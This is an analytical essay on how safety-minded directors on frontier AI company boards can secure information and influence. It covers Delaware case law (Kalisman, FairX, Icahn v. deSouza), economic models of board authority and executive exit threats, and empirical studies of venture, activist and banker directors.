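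Her colleagues can also exclude her without her agreement by creating a special committee, giving it part of the board's power and leaving her off it. Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds CEO Termination Under the Business Judgment Rule* reports, from the Market Basket decision, that directors may do this when they have a rational basis, such as a belief that the excluded director may pass confidences to an adverse party. That standard is easy to meet, and easier still if the director's employer funds the company's critics. A committee can't amend the bylaws or give the board's approval to a merger, but Delaware law doesn't stop a board from letting one decide whether to release a model.

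#### Whether recusal guts the seat

One objection to giving safety advocates board seats is that they would have to sit out the most important decisions. AI safety is a small field, so the people a safety funder trusts often have ties to several labs through friends, relatives, grants or old stock. A crisis at one company also frequently involves another, as a bidder, a partner or a new employer for its staff.

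Supporters reply that a belief about risk isn't a financial interest. They compare a director who thinks a model is dangerous to one who thinks the company has borrowed too much, whom nobody asks to leave when the board discusses debt. They are right about Delaware law, because courts test for financial interests and loyalty to other people, and an opinion about risk doesn't meet either test.

The reply is weaker for a director whose employer holds the same belief as its mission and pays other organizations to act on it, because her salary might disqualify her even though her opinion doesn't. The belief can also lead her to breach her duty without any conflict of interest. In an ordinary corporation, a director does this if she votes for a delay that she expects to leave stockholders worse off.

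One or two recusals can change the outcome of a board vote. Suppose four of a board's seven directors are safety-minded. If one of them recuses, the board splits three to three and neither side can pass anything. If two recuse, the other side can pass motions three to two.

A funder can avoid most of this by choosing someone it trusts but doesn't employ, who has no shares in rival labs and no close relatives there. But such a person may have no right to tell the funder what she learns.

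### What a director may see

Delaware judges call a director's formal right to information "essentially unfettered". A director may see whatever the other directors see. That includes advice from the company's lawyers, because the law treats the whole board as their client.

*Hyde Park Venture Partners Fund III, L.P. v. FairXchange, LLC* (Laster, 2023) recounts an early case, Moore v. Cordant (1996). Moore had financed a management buyout in return for preferred stock and a contractual right to name a director. When Moore turned down an offer to buy back its shares, the rest of the board began meeting about the buyback without Moore's director. Moore sued and asked for the papers the other directors had received. The company refused, citing attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps legal advice confidential. The judge ordered the company to hand over the papers because Moore's director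 had been one of the lawyers' clients throughout, and since everyone understood that he represented Moore, the company couldn't withhold them from Moore either.

Later rulings settled on three lawful ways to limit a director's access to legal advice. The parties can agree on limits in advance. The board can openly form a committee that excludes the director and hires its own lawyers. Finally, if the director and the company become adversaries on some subject, the company can withhold advice on that subject once the director knows of the conflict.

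Simply keeping quiet is not one of the permitted ways to withhold information from a director, as the directors of Morgans Hotel Group learned. Jason Kalisman sat on their board and had co-founded the company's largest stockholder, which owned about 13.9%. In March 2013 his firm announced that it would run its own candidates for the board. The other directors began planning a deal that would give a large block of stock to a fellow director's firm, and when Kalisman asked, they told him nothing was being planned. On a Friday he received eleven documents, totaling about 385 pages, for a board meeting the next afternoon, where he objected but was outvoted.

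Laster (2013), in *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al*, held that the company couldn't use privilege to keep its earlier legal advice from Kalisman, a director. The other directors argued that he would misuse it. Laster answered that fear of a leak is no reason to withhold information from a director, though concrete evidence of a planned misuse might be. This conflicts less with the Market Basket decision than it first appears to, because directors who distrust a colleague can still form a committee, as long as they do so openly.

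The ruling in Kalisman's case came 18 days after the vote, but his lawsuit helped slow the deal, and the company put off part of it. Delaware courts usually won't let a director sue on the company's behalf if the stockholder who nominated him can do it instead, so his firm, a large stockholder, joined the case. A foundation that got its seat through a grant and owns no shares couldn't have done that.

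Ira Weiss fared worse at FairX, a futures exchange. He was a partner in a venture capital firm whose funds owned about 15% of it, and he held the preferred stockholders' seat on its three-person board. In October 2021 the cryptocurrency company Coinbase offered to buy FairX. It soon raised its price from $285 million to $330 million and increased the share that key employees would get at closing. Weiss wanted to hire a banker and look for other buyers. The other two directors, one of them the chief executive, wanted the Coinbase deal and started leaving him out. Weiss formally demanded documents on December 7. The next day a majority of the preferred stockholders removed him, and the company told him that his request was "no longer relevant".

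In 2023 Laster ordered FairX to give Weiss's funds the legal advice from his time on the board. The sale had closed more than a year earlier, and the funds were disputing only what their shares had been worth. That order of events is worrying for a safety director. Weiss's right to information was as strong as Delaware law makes it, but he lost it the day after he used it, because his funds shared the seat with other investors who could outvote them.

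A director may also be left uninformed without anyone breaking the law. Management has no general duty to volunteer every test result, and a director can't ask for a document she doesn't know exists. The board also doesn't have to announce everything it will discuss. Akin notes that at regular meetings, silence about an agenda item isn't deception. But an outright lie or a misleading half-truth is deceptive, and it may let a court undo what the board decided. OpenAI's directors complained in 2023 about their chief executive's candor. The rule against deception addresses that kind of problem, but a director can use it only if she finds out she was deceived.

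A safety funder could deal with some of this in the agreement that creates the seat. The agreement could require the company to send every director the results of specified safety tests a set number of days before any release, so that directors wouldn't have to ask for them.

### What a director may tell others

#### The funder

A nominee director's right to share board information is less certain than the right to see it. The main recent ruling involves the investor Carl Icahn and Illumina, a gene-sequencing company that had bought the cancer-test maker GRAIL over the objections of American and European regulators. Icahn's companies owned about 1.4% of Illumina. In 2023 they ran three candidates for its board, and stockholders elected one, Andrew Teno, an employee of another Icahn company. Teno passed privileged board material to Icahn, whose companies used it to sue Illumina's directors.

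In *Icahn Partners LP et al. v. Francis deSouza et al*, Fioravanti (2024) struck the material from the lawsuit. He read the earlier cases as letting a director share confidential information with a stockholder in two situations. In the first, the stockholder put the director on the board through a contract or its own voting power. In the second, the director also controls the stockholder or owes it fiduciary duties, as Weiss did with the funds he managed. Laster had explained the second situation by saying that a person has only one brain and can't keep the company's secrets separate from the rest of what he knows.

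Teno fit neither. Icahn had nominated him, but other shareholders' votes elected him, and he was an ordinary employee who managed none of the companies that sued. He had also agreed to a code of conduct that barred him from sharing confidential information. He had once told another director over dinner that he told Icahn "the important stuff" and heard no objection, but that didn't change the result.

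The Delaware Supreme Court declined to hear an early appeal in *Icahn Partners LP v. deSouza* (2024), so this remains one trial judge's reading. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the judge's ruling leaves open whether a stockholder can still receive information after its right to the seat has lapsed, and whether a right to have the board nominate someone counts as a right to appoint.

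Under this ruling and the Zync decision, a director's job at a foundation can give her a conflict of interest without entitling her to share board information with the foundation. A foundation's president or trustee would have a better claim to share it, because they owe the foundation fiduciary duties. A funder with a contractual right to the seat also has a better claim, though the cases all involve investors and nobody has tested the rule on a grantmaker without shares. The safest course is to agree in writing at the start who at the foundation may see board material, on which subjects, and for what purpose.

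California courts may be stricter than Delaware's. JD Supra's *California And Vice Chancellor Laster Are 180˚ Apart* contrasts the FairX ruling with Coley v. Eskaton, a 2020 California case about disclosures by a director whom a nonprofit's controlling member had elected to its board. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in California but incorporated in Delaware, and American courts normally apply the law of the state of incorporation to a director's duties.

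Allowing a director to share information with the funder doesn't allow the funder to share it with anyone else. Fioravanti quotes an article co-written by Laster that compares the arrangement to a silo, because information can move within it but not out of it. A foundation that learned of a dangerous capability this way couldn't warn its other grantees or publish a report about it. It would also become an insider for trading purposes, which would restrict when it could sell its shares in a listed company.

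#### Regulators

None of these rulings involved a director who took a safety concern to the government. Under federal law, a confidentiality agreement can't stop someone from reporting a possible securities violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and trade secret law protects a person who confidentially tells an official about a suspected violation of the law. Both protections depend on a suspected violation, and a company can build an alarming model without breaking any law. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, but it doesn't cover outside directors because they aren't employees.

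A director who wants to go to a regulator should therefore ask the board to agree first, even if she expects a refusal, because its agreement would remove most of these difficulties. She should also get her own lawyer and leave the company's legal advice out of what she discloses, since the privilege over that advice belongs to the company and one director can't waive it.

#### The public

A director has the least freedom in what she makes public. Publishing confidential test results without the board's approval would probably breach her duty to the company, however good her reasons, and would give her colleagues the evidence of misuse that the directors in Kalisman's case lacked. She can still speak about AI risk in general, and she can resign.

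Resigning is a stronger form of protest at a listed company. If a director leaves over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, and an executive officer knows about the disagreement, federal securities rules require the company to describe it in a public filing within four business days. If she has written a letter explaining why she left, the company must file that too. A director who resigns from a private company has to make her objections known herself, without revealing the company's confidential information.

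## Economic models of boards facing executives who can leave

A director with a secure seat, a right to every document and enough allies to win a vote may still be unable to change what the company does, because executives usually know more than she does and can take their skills elsewhere. Economists have modeled both problems since the 1990s. Their models help show when a board's legal power gives it real control, though they aren't about AI companies.

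### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate the right to decide (formal authority) from effective control over decisions (real authority). In their model, a principal, such as a board, and an agent, such as its management, can carry out one of several projects. The projects all look alike until someone investigates, and some would turn out badly, so neither party wants to pick one blindly. The principal learns everything about the projects with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. The same is true of the agent, with probability e. Each can raise its own probability by working harder.

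An informed principal picks her own favorite project. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his favorite and she approves it, because she expects it to be better for her than doing nothing. He therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e, where E and e are the probabilities that the principal and the agent are informed. In a hypothetical AI company, the board might have a 20% chance of understanding a decision and the managers a 90% chance. Although the board has formal authority in every case, its preference would prevail 20% of the time and the managers' 72% of the time. In the other 8%, nothing would happen.

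How hard each side works depends on how hard the other works. The principal's marginal gain from investigating is (1 − αe)B, where B is what her favorite project is worth to her and α is the fraction of B that she can expect from the agent's favorite. She investigates more when the stakes are high and when she and the agent want different things. The agent's marginal gain is (1 − E)b, where b is what his favorite is worth to him. If the board raises E from 0.2 to 0.6, his marginal gain halves, and he searches less for projects. A safety director may accept that loss of effort, but colleagues who care mostly about growth will count it against her.

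Several ordinary features of boards reduce E. Overloaded principals investigate each matter less. If several principals share the benefits of oversight, each has less reason to do the work, though in some versions of the model having more people investigate makes up for this. Urgency also reduces E, because a principal who loses money by waiting makes a cursory check and then approves. Aghion and Tirole note that a manager with a plan the principal would dislike might gain by proposing it late, although the delay could make the principal suspicious. Seven part-time directors who hear on Monday about a model due for release on Friday face all these problems.

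Even an uninformed board can sometimes constrain managers, however. In the basic model, it approves whatever they propose because their favorite project never harms it. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case where one project would harm the principal and the agent can prove which one it is. The principal can then refuse to approve anything until the agent has ruled that project out. A safety director could seek a similar rule, under which the board approves no new AI model until managers produce specified test results. The directors would still have to be willing to delay a release.

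### Why a strict monitor hears less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models a board that both advises and monitors the chief executive, who has some choice about how much it knows. If he shares what he knows, he gets better advice but also closer monitoring. An independent board is a tougher monitor, so he may tell it less. Shareholders can therefore be better off with a board that is friendly to management.

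Suppose, for illustration, that a chief executive gains 10 from good advice and loses 40 if the board overrules him. He will share a problem if the chance that an informed board overrules him is below 25%. He will therefore tell a friendly board that would overrule him 10% of the time, but not a strict board that would do so 50% of the time. Because the strict board doesn't hear about the problem, it may intervene less often than the friendly one.

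This is a problem for safety funders, who want their nominee to be a strict monitor. Executives might tell the other directors less if she is on the board, since she is entitled to see whatever they see. But the argument for friendly boards concerns shareholders' returns, and a friendly board that hears about a dangerous model may still let the company release it.

A safety director can make the chief executive more willing to share problems by giving him useful technical advice. If her advice were worth 24 to him instead of 10, he would share the problem even if the chance of being overruled were as high as 60%. A contractual duty to send directors test results would help more because it takes the choice away from him, though he would still decide whether to mention anything the contract doesn't list.

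Directors can also hide their doubts about a chief executive from each other. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, describe a 1998 model by Warther in which each director privately receives evidence about the chief executive's ability. A director who reveals bad evidence risks losing her seat if she turns out to be in the minority. Four of seven directors could therefore each doubt the chief executive and never discover that they are a majority.

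### How success weakens a board

The models discussed so far take the board's membership as given, but chief executives influence who joins. Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach modeled this in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998). In their model, a chief executive runs the company for a while, and the board uses the results to judge his ability. It can then replace him, or keep him and bargain with him over his pay and who fills vacancies on the board. Afterward, the board decides whether to make the effort to assess his ability more closely, which might lead it to dismiss him. More independent directors are more willing to make that effort, so he wants less independent ones.

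A chief executive's bargaining power comes from how able he seems compared with possible successors. If he has a strong record, he can get both higher pay and a less independent board, but he wins larger concessions on independence. This is because directors think their current level of independence is about right, and a small move away from an ideal point does them little harm. Suppose the board's loss is the square of the distance moved. Moving 0.1 away then creates a loss of 0.01, while raising his pay by 0.1 creates a loss of 0.1.

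The timing is bad for a safety funder because, after a run of successful products, an AI company may have its most trusted chief executive, its least demanding board and its most powerful models at the same time. The other directors can also easily concede a lone safety director's seat to the chief executive, because they never wanted as much scrutiny as she did. A contractual or charter right to the seat would stop them from trading it away, but the chief executive could still bargain over the other seats.

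The evidence for this model is mixed. Adams and colleagues report that Boone and coauthors found less independent boards at companies whose chief executives had served longer and owned more shares, as the model predicts. Baker and Gompers found slightly more outside directors at companies whose chief executives had served longer, but the relationship was not statistically significant. Adams and colleagues also caution against assuming that a weak board is a mistake, because it may have been the best arrangement the company could get.

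A weak board can even have advantages. In a 2003 model by Almazan and Suarez, which the same survey describes, a board strong enough to dismiss a chief executive whenever a better option appears can also use that threat to reduce his rewards. He expects this, so he puts less effort into the company. An AI founder who expects the board to replace him might instead manage the most important relationships himself, so that dismissing him would hurt the company.

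### Skills the company cannot own

*A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (Hart and Moore 1991, published in a journal in 1994) studies an entrepreneur who borrows from an investor to start a project. The contract gives the investor the project's assets if the entrepreneur stops paying or walks out, but nobody can force the entrepreneur to work. After a walkout, the two bargain again. The investor then gets either the value of the assets without the entrepreneur or half of the returns the project would still earn with him, whichever is larger.

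In one of their examples, a project earns 10 in each of three periods with the entrepreneur, and its assets would earn 4 in each period without him. The project earns 30 in total, but the investor can't count on more than 15, whatever the contract promises. If the assets would earn 6 a period without him, she can count on 18. Investors foresee this, so some profitable projects never get funding.

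A board is in a similar position. It can fire an executive and cut off his access to the company's property, but its bargaining power depends on what that property is worth without him. A grocery chain like Market Basket still has its stores and warehouses when a manager leaves. An AI company keeps its trained models, data and contracts for computing power, but the models lose value as rivals release better ones, and the company needs skilled researchers to keep up. If AI systems came to do most of the research, an executive's threat to leave would weaken, because the company would own more of what it needs.

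Hart and Moore assume that the entrepreneur can earn nothing elsewhere, but leading AI researchers can earn a great deal, so their threat to leave is stronger. Colleagues and clients may also follow them. *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms* (Rajan and Zingales, 2001) describes how Maurice Saatchi, chairman of the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi, left after institutional investors tried to curtail his pay. Many key executives and some important clients went with him. The executives had grown used to working with him and would have been much less productive with anyone else.

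The same two economists had set out the underlying theory in *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998). They argued that power comes from access to a critical resource as well as from ownership. An employee who gets access to a machine, an idea or an important person can specialize in working with it and so become valuable to the company. Unlike ownership, access gives power only to people who make good use of it. Whoever grants access therefore helps decide who will be powerful later.

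Rajan and Zingales conclude that Saatchi's directors should have acted much earlier, by helping to decide who reported to whom and who saw which clients, so that fewer relationships depended on one man. An AI company's board could likewise insist that several executives deal with the main investors and computing suppliers, and that the head of safety has regular contact with directors. This is a lot to ask of part-time directors, and Rajan and Zingales accept that the drawbacks of such close involvement may outweigh the benefits. A safety director would have the best chance of arranging this while the company is small, before anyone has become irreplaceable.

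### One dismissal, with invented numbers

Suppose a board thinks its chief executive is handling safety badly and is considering a successor. The directors score each outcome on a single scale that covers both safety and money. With invented numbers, the company scores 60 under the current chief executive, 100 under the successor if the staff stay, and 10 if they leave.

Let q be the probability that dismissing the chief executive causes a mass departure. The expected value of dismissal is 100(1 − q) + 10q, or 100 − 90q. This exceeds the 60 from keeping him only if q is below about 0.44. Even a board that strongly prefers the successor should therefore keep the current chief executive if it thinks the chance of a mass departure is 50%.

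The limit is lower if those who leave would rebuild the same work at a rival that the board considers less safe. If the directors score that outcome at −20 instead of 10, dismissal is worth 100 − 120q, and q must be below 0.33. The exit threat may therefore deter safety-minded directors more than others, because a director who cares about AI risk in general has to consider what the rival does, while one who cares only about her own company could ignore it.

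In general, the limit equals the gain from a successful dismissal divided by the difference between the best and worst results of dismissing. The table shows how the limit responds when one number changes.

| Situation | Keep the chief executive | Dismiss, staff stay | Dismiss, staff leave | Dismissal pays if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 60 | 100 | 10 | 0.44 |
| Staff rebuild at a less safe rival | 60 | 100 | −20 | 0.33 |
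| The successor is mediocre | 60 | 80 | 10 | 0.29 |
| The company can recover from departures | 60 | 100 | 40 | 0.67 |
| The chief executive is much worse | 20 | 100 | 10 | 0.89 |

The exit threat also matters when the board isn't about to dismiss the chief executive. If q is 0.3, dismissal is worth 73 to the board, compared with 60 for keeping him. If he knows this and wants to stay, he has reason to offer safety concessions worth up to 13 to the board. If q is 0.5, dismissal is worth only 55, so he can refuse every request without fearing for his job. Staff loyalty to him can therefore weaken the board's everyday oversight even if nobody mentions it.

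A board may have more success with smaller decisions. Suppose that delaying a model by two months would raise the company's value from 60 to 65 if staff stay, and that a mass departure would again reduce it to 10. The gain is so small that the delay is worthwhile only if q is below about 0.09. But far fewer people would quit over a two-month delay than over the dismissal of a leader they admire, so this stricter limit may be easier to meet.

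### What changes the risk of a mass departure

Threatening to leave is much easier than leaving. Staff can sign a letter in an afternoon, as most of OpenAI's did in 2023, and directors then have to guess how many would actually leave. Each employee's decision also depends on what the others do, since few people want to stay at a company that everyone else has left. Small changes in what staff expect their colleagues to do could therefore change q a lot.

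#### Unvested equity

Many employees receive shares that they lose if they leave before a set date. Rajan and Zingales describe this delayed vesting as a kind of glue. An employee with $3 million in unvested shares will want at least that much from a new employer before she moves. But if she expects the chief executive's dismissal to cut the shares' value to $1 million, a rival has to offer her only $1 million. Delayed vesting therefore does less to keep employees just when the board needs them to stay. Employees who think the dismissed chief executive made their shares valuable also have a financial reason to demand his return, even if they never intend to leave.

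#### A rival ready to hire everyone

People who leave to start a new company need money, computers and colleagues with skills they lack. Rajan and Zingales point out that in a fast-moving field, the technology the leavers know may be obsolete by the time they have all this in place. An established rival that offers to hire the whole staff removes most of these obstacles. It also lets teams move together, so nobody has to worry about leaving alone. A board planning a dismissal should ask which companies could make such an offer within days.

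#### A named successor

A credible successor weakens a chief executive's bargaining power. A successor whom the staff already know and respect would lower q and raise the value of a successful dismissal. But the best candidates usually work for the current chief executive, and approaching them may alert him. Outsiders are easier to approach in secret, but staff know less about them.

Adams and colleagues summarize a 2005 model in which Hermalin gives a reason for boards to hire an outsider. The board knows less about an outsider, so he might turn out unusually good, and a diligent board can dismiss him if he turns out badly. This reason is weaker if every dismissal risks losing the staff.

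#### Staff who know the board's reasons

Employees judge for themselves whether the company will be better off under the successor. If they don't know why the directors acted, they have little reason to trust the directors' judgment over their own experience of the chief executive.

Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the listener can verify, from soft information, which the listener must take on trust. A statement that the board has lost confidence in an executive is soft information, while emails that contradict what he told the directors are hard information. The board can authorize the release of such emails, subject to privacy and any risk of a lawsuit. Before they vote, directors should know what evidence they can show the staff the next morning. Weak evidence could backfire by convincing undecided employees that the board had no good reason for its decision.

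#### Dependence on compute contracts

Training frontier models takes enormous computing power, which companies often rent from a few large suppliers. If the contracts stay in force even when the chief executive changes, people who leave lose access to computing power they need for their work. This gives them a reason to stay, and the company loses less if they go.

The effect reverses if the supplier is willing to offer the same capacity to those who leave. The supplier could also pressure the board by withholding future expansion that no contract guarantees. One company may be the main supplier, a large investor and a possible new employer for the staff, in which case a single call from it could change the board's whole calculation. Directors need to read these contracts in advance, particularly any terms that let the supplier withdraw if management changes.

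### What the models leave out

The dismissal example assumes the board has one set of values. Suppose a director who cares mostly about profit scores the current chief executive at 90 and agrees with the other scores. She would support dismissal only if q were below 0.11. If everyone puts q at 0.3, she will vote against dismissal, while a safety director who scores the chief executive at 60 will vote for it. Better information wouldn't settle their disagreement, because they already agree on all the facts about the staff.

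Founders may also have votes as well as skills, as Anthropic's do, which gives them ways to resist a board without leaving.

The models also omit employees who share the safety director's aims and might leave because the board did nothing. Suppose safety researchers have a 50% chance of quitting if the chief executive stays, and their departure would reduce the company's value from 60 to 40. Keeping him is then worth 50, and the board can accept a q of up to 0.56 instead of 0.44. Such researchers can therefore strengthen a safety director's position if the board knows how they feel.

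Their threat may have less influence on the rest of the board, however, especially if they are few and their work brings in little revenue. Leaving would also hurt the director they agree with, because she would lose the people most likely to tell her about a worrying test result. The remaining staff would be more loyal to the chief executive, so q would be higher the next time the board considered dismissing him.

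## Statistical studies of directors who represent someone

Frontier AI companies have had too few safety directors for anyone to study them statistically. Researchers have studied other directors who represent someone, including venture capitalists, hedge fund nominees, bankers and workers' representatives. These studies give some idea of how often an outsider's seat changes what a company does, and what other sources of power the outsider needs.

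In all these studies, the effect of a director is hard to isolate because companies don't get their directors at random. A hedge fund picks companies that are doing badly, and a company may invite a banker onto its board because it already plans to borrow. If the company then changes, the director may have had nothing to do with it. The better studies look for an accident of law or timing that put a certain kind of director on some boards but not on similar ones.

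### How often boards overrule managers

Board meetings are private, so most researchers infer what directors do from public events such as a chief executive's departure. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), in *What Do Boards Really Do?*, read the minutes instead. Eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake each gave them a year of uncensored minutes from between 2007 and 2009. The minutes covered 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, in which directors made 1,422 decisions and heard 1,037 updates.

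The boards disagreed with the chief executive, wholly or partly, in only 2.5% of votes. Directors split among themselves in 3.3%. Managers presented more than one option on only about 1% of issues.

In 63% of meetings, though, the directors voted against the chief executive's wishes, asked for more information or took some initiative of their own at least once. They asked for more information on 8% of issues and took initiative on another 8%. These initiatives ranged from revising the details of a lease to writing a new policy.

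A low rate of disagreement could mean that boards are passive, or that managers don't propose things they expect the board to reject. The minutes don't show which is true because they leave out what directors and executives tell each other between meetings. They also show that at least two of the boards forced out a chief executive with no sign of it in the public record. Studies that use public data therefore probably undercount such removals, which are the most drastic action a board can take.

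Government ministers appoint these directors, who get a small fee per meeting and have no financial stake in the company's success. An AI company's board might argue more, because its founders and investors have billions at stake. Still, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that boards asked for information about three times as often as they overruled anyone, and a safety director should probably expect a similar ratio. She could also ask managers to bring the board a second option, such as a limited release alongside a full one, because directors who see only one plan can do little except approve it or fight it.

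### Venture capitalists and control of the board

Venture capitalists usually start with a minority of board seats and often end up with control. Ewens and Malenko (2025), in *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, used securities filings and commercial databases to follow the boards of 7,780 American startups from 2002 to 2017. They classified each director as an executive, an investor or an independent affiliated with neither side.

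After the first round of venture funding, executives controlled 48% of boards and investors 20%. On most of the remaining 32%, neither side had a majority and independent directors could break ties. This shared control was the most common arrangement after the second round. By the fourth round, investors controlled 62% of boards. Investors who controlled a board one year had an 89% chance of still controlling it the next.

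The median board had three directors after the first round and five after the second. Even if everyone kept their promises, an early backer with one seat would therefore have gone from a third of the votes to a fifth in a single round.

Investors own more of a company after each round, but that explains only part of their growing control. Ewens and Malenko still found the shift when they compared startups whose founders had similar stakes, although many startups don't report the valuations needed for this test. Startups' need for money also seems to matter. When Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, some kinds of startup no longer had to buy expensive hardware. Executives' control of these startups' early boards rose by about 7 percentage points from a base of 36%, relative to startups in less affected industries, and investors' control fell by about 7 points from a base of 29%.

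A longer trend is consistent with this. As private capital became more plentiful, the share of second-round boards controlled by investors fell from 60% among startups first funded in 2003 to about 25% among those first funded in 2013.

The implications for frontier AI companies are unclear. They need far more money than ordinary startups, which should help investors, but so many investors want to fund them that founders can choose the ones who ask for least. A safety funder gains little either way if it made one early grant and can't contribute much to later rounds.

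#### What a majority is worth

Investors with a minority of board seats can still get some of what they want, but they may have to pay for it. Broughman and Fried, in earlier work that Ewens and Malenko discuss, studied sales of startups whose investors were entitled to be paid first. When the investors didn't control the board, common stockholders were more likely to receive something before the investors had been paid in full. The investors needed other directors to agree to the sale, so they gave up part of their own money in return. A foundation has no sale proceeds to share with anyone whose vote it needs.

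Investors also rarely get contracts that shift control of the board when something goes wrong. In Kaplan and Strömberg's sample of 213 venture contracts, one made board control depend on the company's financial performance, and none made it depend on anything nonfinancial. A safety funder might want the right to extra seats once a company's models pass a certain level of danger, which seems sensible, but even investors with large stakes have hardly ever obtained a similar right.

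#### The independent director with the deciding vote

A funder that can't win a majority may do better with an independent director whom both sides trust. Ewens and Malenko found that a startup was 7.5 percentage points more likely to have an independent director if its first round included one of the investors who had most often replaced chief executives at their other companies. The average likelihood was 37%. Independent directors who joined before investors took control were less likely to have past connections with either side. Founders and investors seem to want a neutral person on the board when they expect to disagree.

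The data record who sat on each board but not how anyone voted, so the mediating role of these directors is inferred. Still, it suggests that a safety funder with limited bargaining power might do better to seek a seat for an open-minded independent than for a loyal ally. On a board of seven, one ally may be outvoted for years, while an independent could decide the outcome whenever the others are evenly split.

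The study underrepresents Californian startups, because those that raise money within the state can often avoid the filings it uses. It also treats all investors as one group, so a safety funder with shares would count toward investor control even if it disagreed with every other investor.

### What happens after a founder is replaced

A board's strongest power is replacing the chief executive, and venture capitalists use it fairly often. Ewens and Marx (2017), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, studied 11,929 startups founded between 1995 and 2008. About 15% of the startups replaced at least one founder, and almost 40% of the replaced founders appear to have stayed at the company in another role.

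Startups that replaced a founder did worse on average, but that may be because investors step in when a company is already struggling. To account for this, Ewens and Marx used changes in how 14 states enforced non-compete agreements, which stop employees from moving to a competitor. Stricter enforcement made good outside executives harder to hire, and startups replaced fewer founders. They replaced more when a state relaxed enforcement.

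Where these legal changes affected whether a founder was replaced, replacement made a stock market listing or an attractive sale more likely. The benefit was larger for founders in top executive roles and appeared to be larger when the replaced founder left the company altogether.

This method has a weakness that is a particular problem for AI companies. Non-compete rules also affect ordinary employees, so a change in the law could help or hurt a startup even if no founder is replaced. California enforces almost no non-competes, so a board there can recruit a successor from a competitor fairly easily, but its researchers can follow the old chief executive just as easily.

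Other studies give a mixed picture. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prominent Investors Do Startups a Favor by Booting Their CEOs* (2016) reports that startups are more likely to replace their CEOs as more prominent investors join, that performance then improves substantially, and that the successors are disproportionately outsiders who have run a startup before. Chen (2021), in *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs*, found that, among 4,172 Danish startups, those that replaced their founder were much more likely to fail, but the survivors among them grew considerably faster. Chen attributes replacement partly to mismatches between a founder's ability and the quality of the business. On this account, the best and worst startups are the most likely to change leaders, with abler managers replacing weaker founders and weaker managers replacing abler ones.

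All three studies measure commercial success. A new chief executive who took an AI company public two years sooner would be an improvement by that measure, but a safety funder might think the change made things worse.

#### Whether staff follow

The economic models of exit threats depend on how many employees leave with a dismissed leader, and there is now some direct evidence about this. Kim and Kim (2026), in *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention*, used US Census records to study startups whose founder died prematurely, since a death is unlikely to be a response to the company's problems. Significantly more employees left afterward. The effect was stronger in older and larger startups, and among employees who had worked with the founder longer.

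As a company ages, investors tend to gain more control of its board, but according to Kim and Kim, a founder's departure also drives away more people. A board may therefore gain the votes to dismiss a founder at about the time it becomes more dangerous to do so.

A company might lose fewer staff after dismissing its founder than after the founder's death if the board has a successor ready, but it might lose more if the dismissed founder then hires former colleagues.

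### Hedge funds that win seats at listed companies

Activist hedge funds buy a small stake in a listed company and demand changes. They usually get board seats by negotiation. In 2016 activists won a record 131 seats, 95% of them through settlements in which the company agreed to appoint their candidates without a contested election.

Chief executives often leave soon after activist nominees join the board. *Activist Directors and Agency Costs* (2019), by Coffee, Jackson and colleagues, cites a study by the consulting firm FTI which found that 34% left within one year and 55% within two. An earlier study of settlements found that 19% left within a year, although only about 3% of the agreements provided for the chief executive to leave. The nominees did not cause all of these departures, because activists target companies that are performing badly, where many chief executives would have left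 anyway. The investment bank Lazard put annual chief executive turnover at 23% for companies that activists targeted and 12% for others.

Activists manage this with very few directors. In the 475 settlements from 2000 to 2015 that Coffee and colleagues collected, activists got 1.76 seats on average. Chief executives settle because they fear losing their jobs in an election that the activist might win with other shareholders' votes. A nominee's influence on the board depends partly on the activist's ability to contest the following year's election.

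#### Information leaks

Coffee and colleagues mainly studied what happens to a company's secrets. They looked at the official filings in which listed companies announce important events. For each filing, they measured what percentage of the share price's movement over the surrounding days had happened by the day before the announcement. For example, if a stock rises $10 over those days and $6 of the rise happens by the day before, the measure is 60%. A higher figure suggests that someone was trading on the news before it was public.

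The study compared companies that had appointed an activist's nominee with similar companies that hadn't, over roughly four months before and after the appointment. The measure rose by 7.5 percentage points more at the first group in the main analysis, and by 25 points more in an alternative analysis that excluded cases where the price first moved in the wrong direction. The effect was no longer statistically significant over a full year on each side. The study does not identify who traded or establish whether anyone broke the law.

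In their summary, they blame leaks on nominees who work for the hedge fund, but the numbers don't support this very well. In the main analysis, leakage rose by 7.6 points when the fund's employees joined the board and by 7.3 points when only outsiders did. In the alternative analysis, the increase was larger for outsiders. The estimates for outsiders are less precise because there are fewer of them, and the difference between the groups isn't statistically significant in either analysis.

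The evidence on confidentiality rules is better. Leakage rose by 11 points when the company hadn't publicly disclosed a rule on sharing information and by 6 points when it had. In the alternative analysis, the figures were 50 and 5, and that difference was significant. The stock market also reacted more favorably to settlements that contained or referred to an express restriction, but only 19% of them did.

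A safety foundation has no trading desk, so it mostly lacks the financial motive for leaks. But an AI company's other directors might cite findings like these to argue against giving a funder's nominee sensitive test results. A written agreement on who at the foundation may see board material would help to answer that objection, and a funder needs one anyway for legal reasons.

#### What the seat is used for

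Activists typically sell their shares after about a year, and many of their demands, such as cutting costs or returning cash to shareholders, can produce results in that time. The Strategic Management Society's *Activist board members can be a boon for shareholders* describes research by Connelly, DesJardine and colleagues, who found that activist directors tend to make managers more short-sighted and that reports of harm to other stakeholders increase. Nominee directors can evidently benefit shareholders at the expense of people outside the boardroom. If financial activists ever won board seats at a listed AI company, a safety director might have to spend much of her time opposing them.

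### Bankers who serve their banks

A banker on a company's board has a duty to that company but works for a bank that wants to lend to it. Güner, Malmendier and Tate (2007), in *Financial Expertise of Directors*, tested whether the company's decisions reflect the banker's duty or the bank's interest. They followed 282 large American companies from 1988 to 2001 and recorded the main occupation of every outside director. A commercial banker sat on the board in 27% of the company-years.
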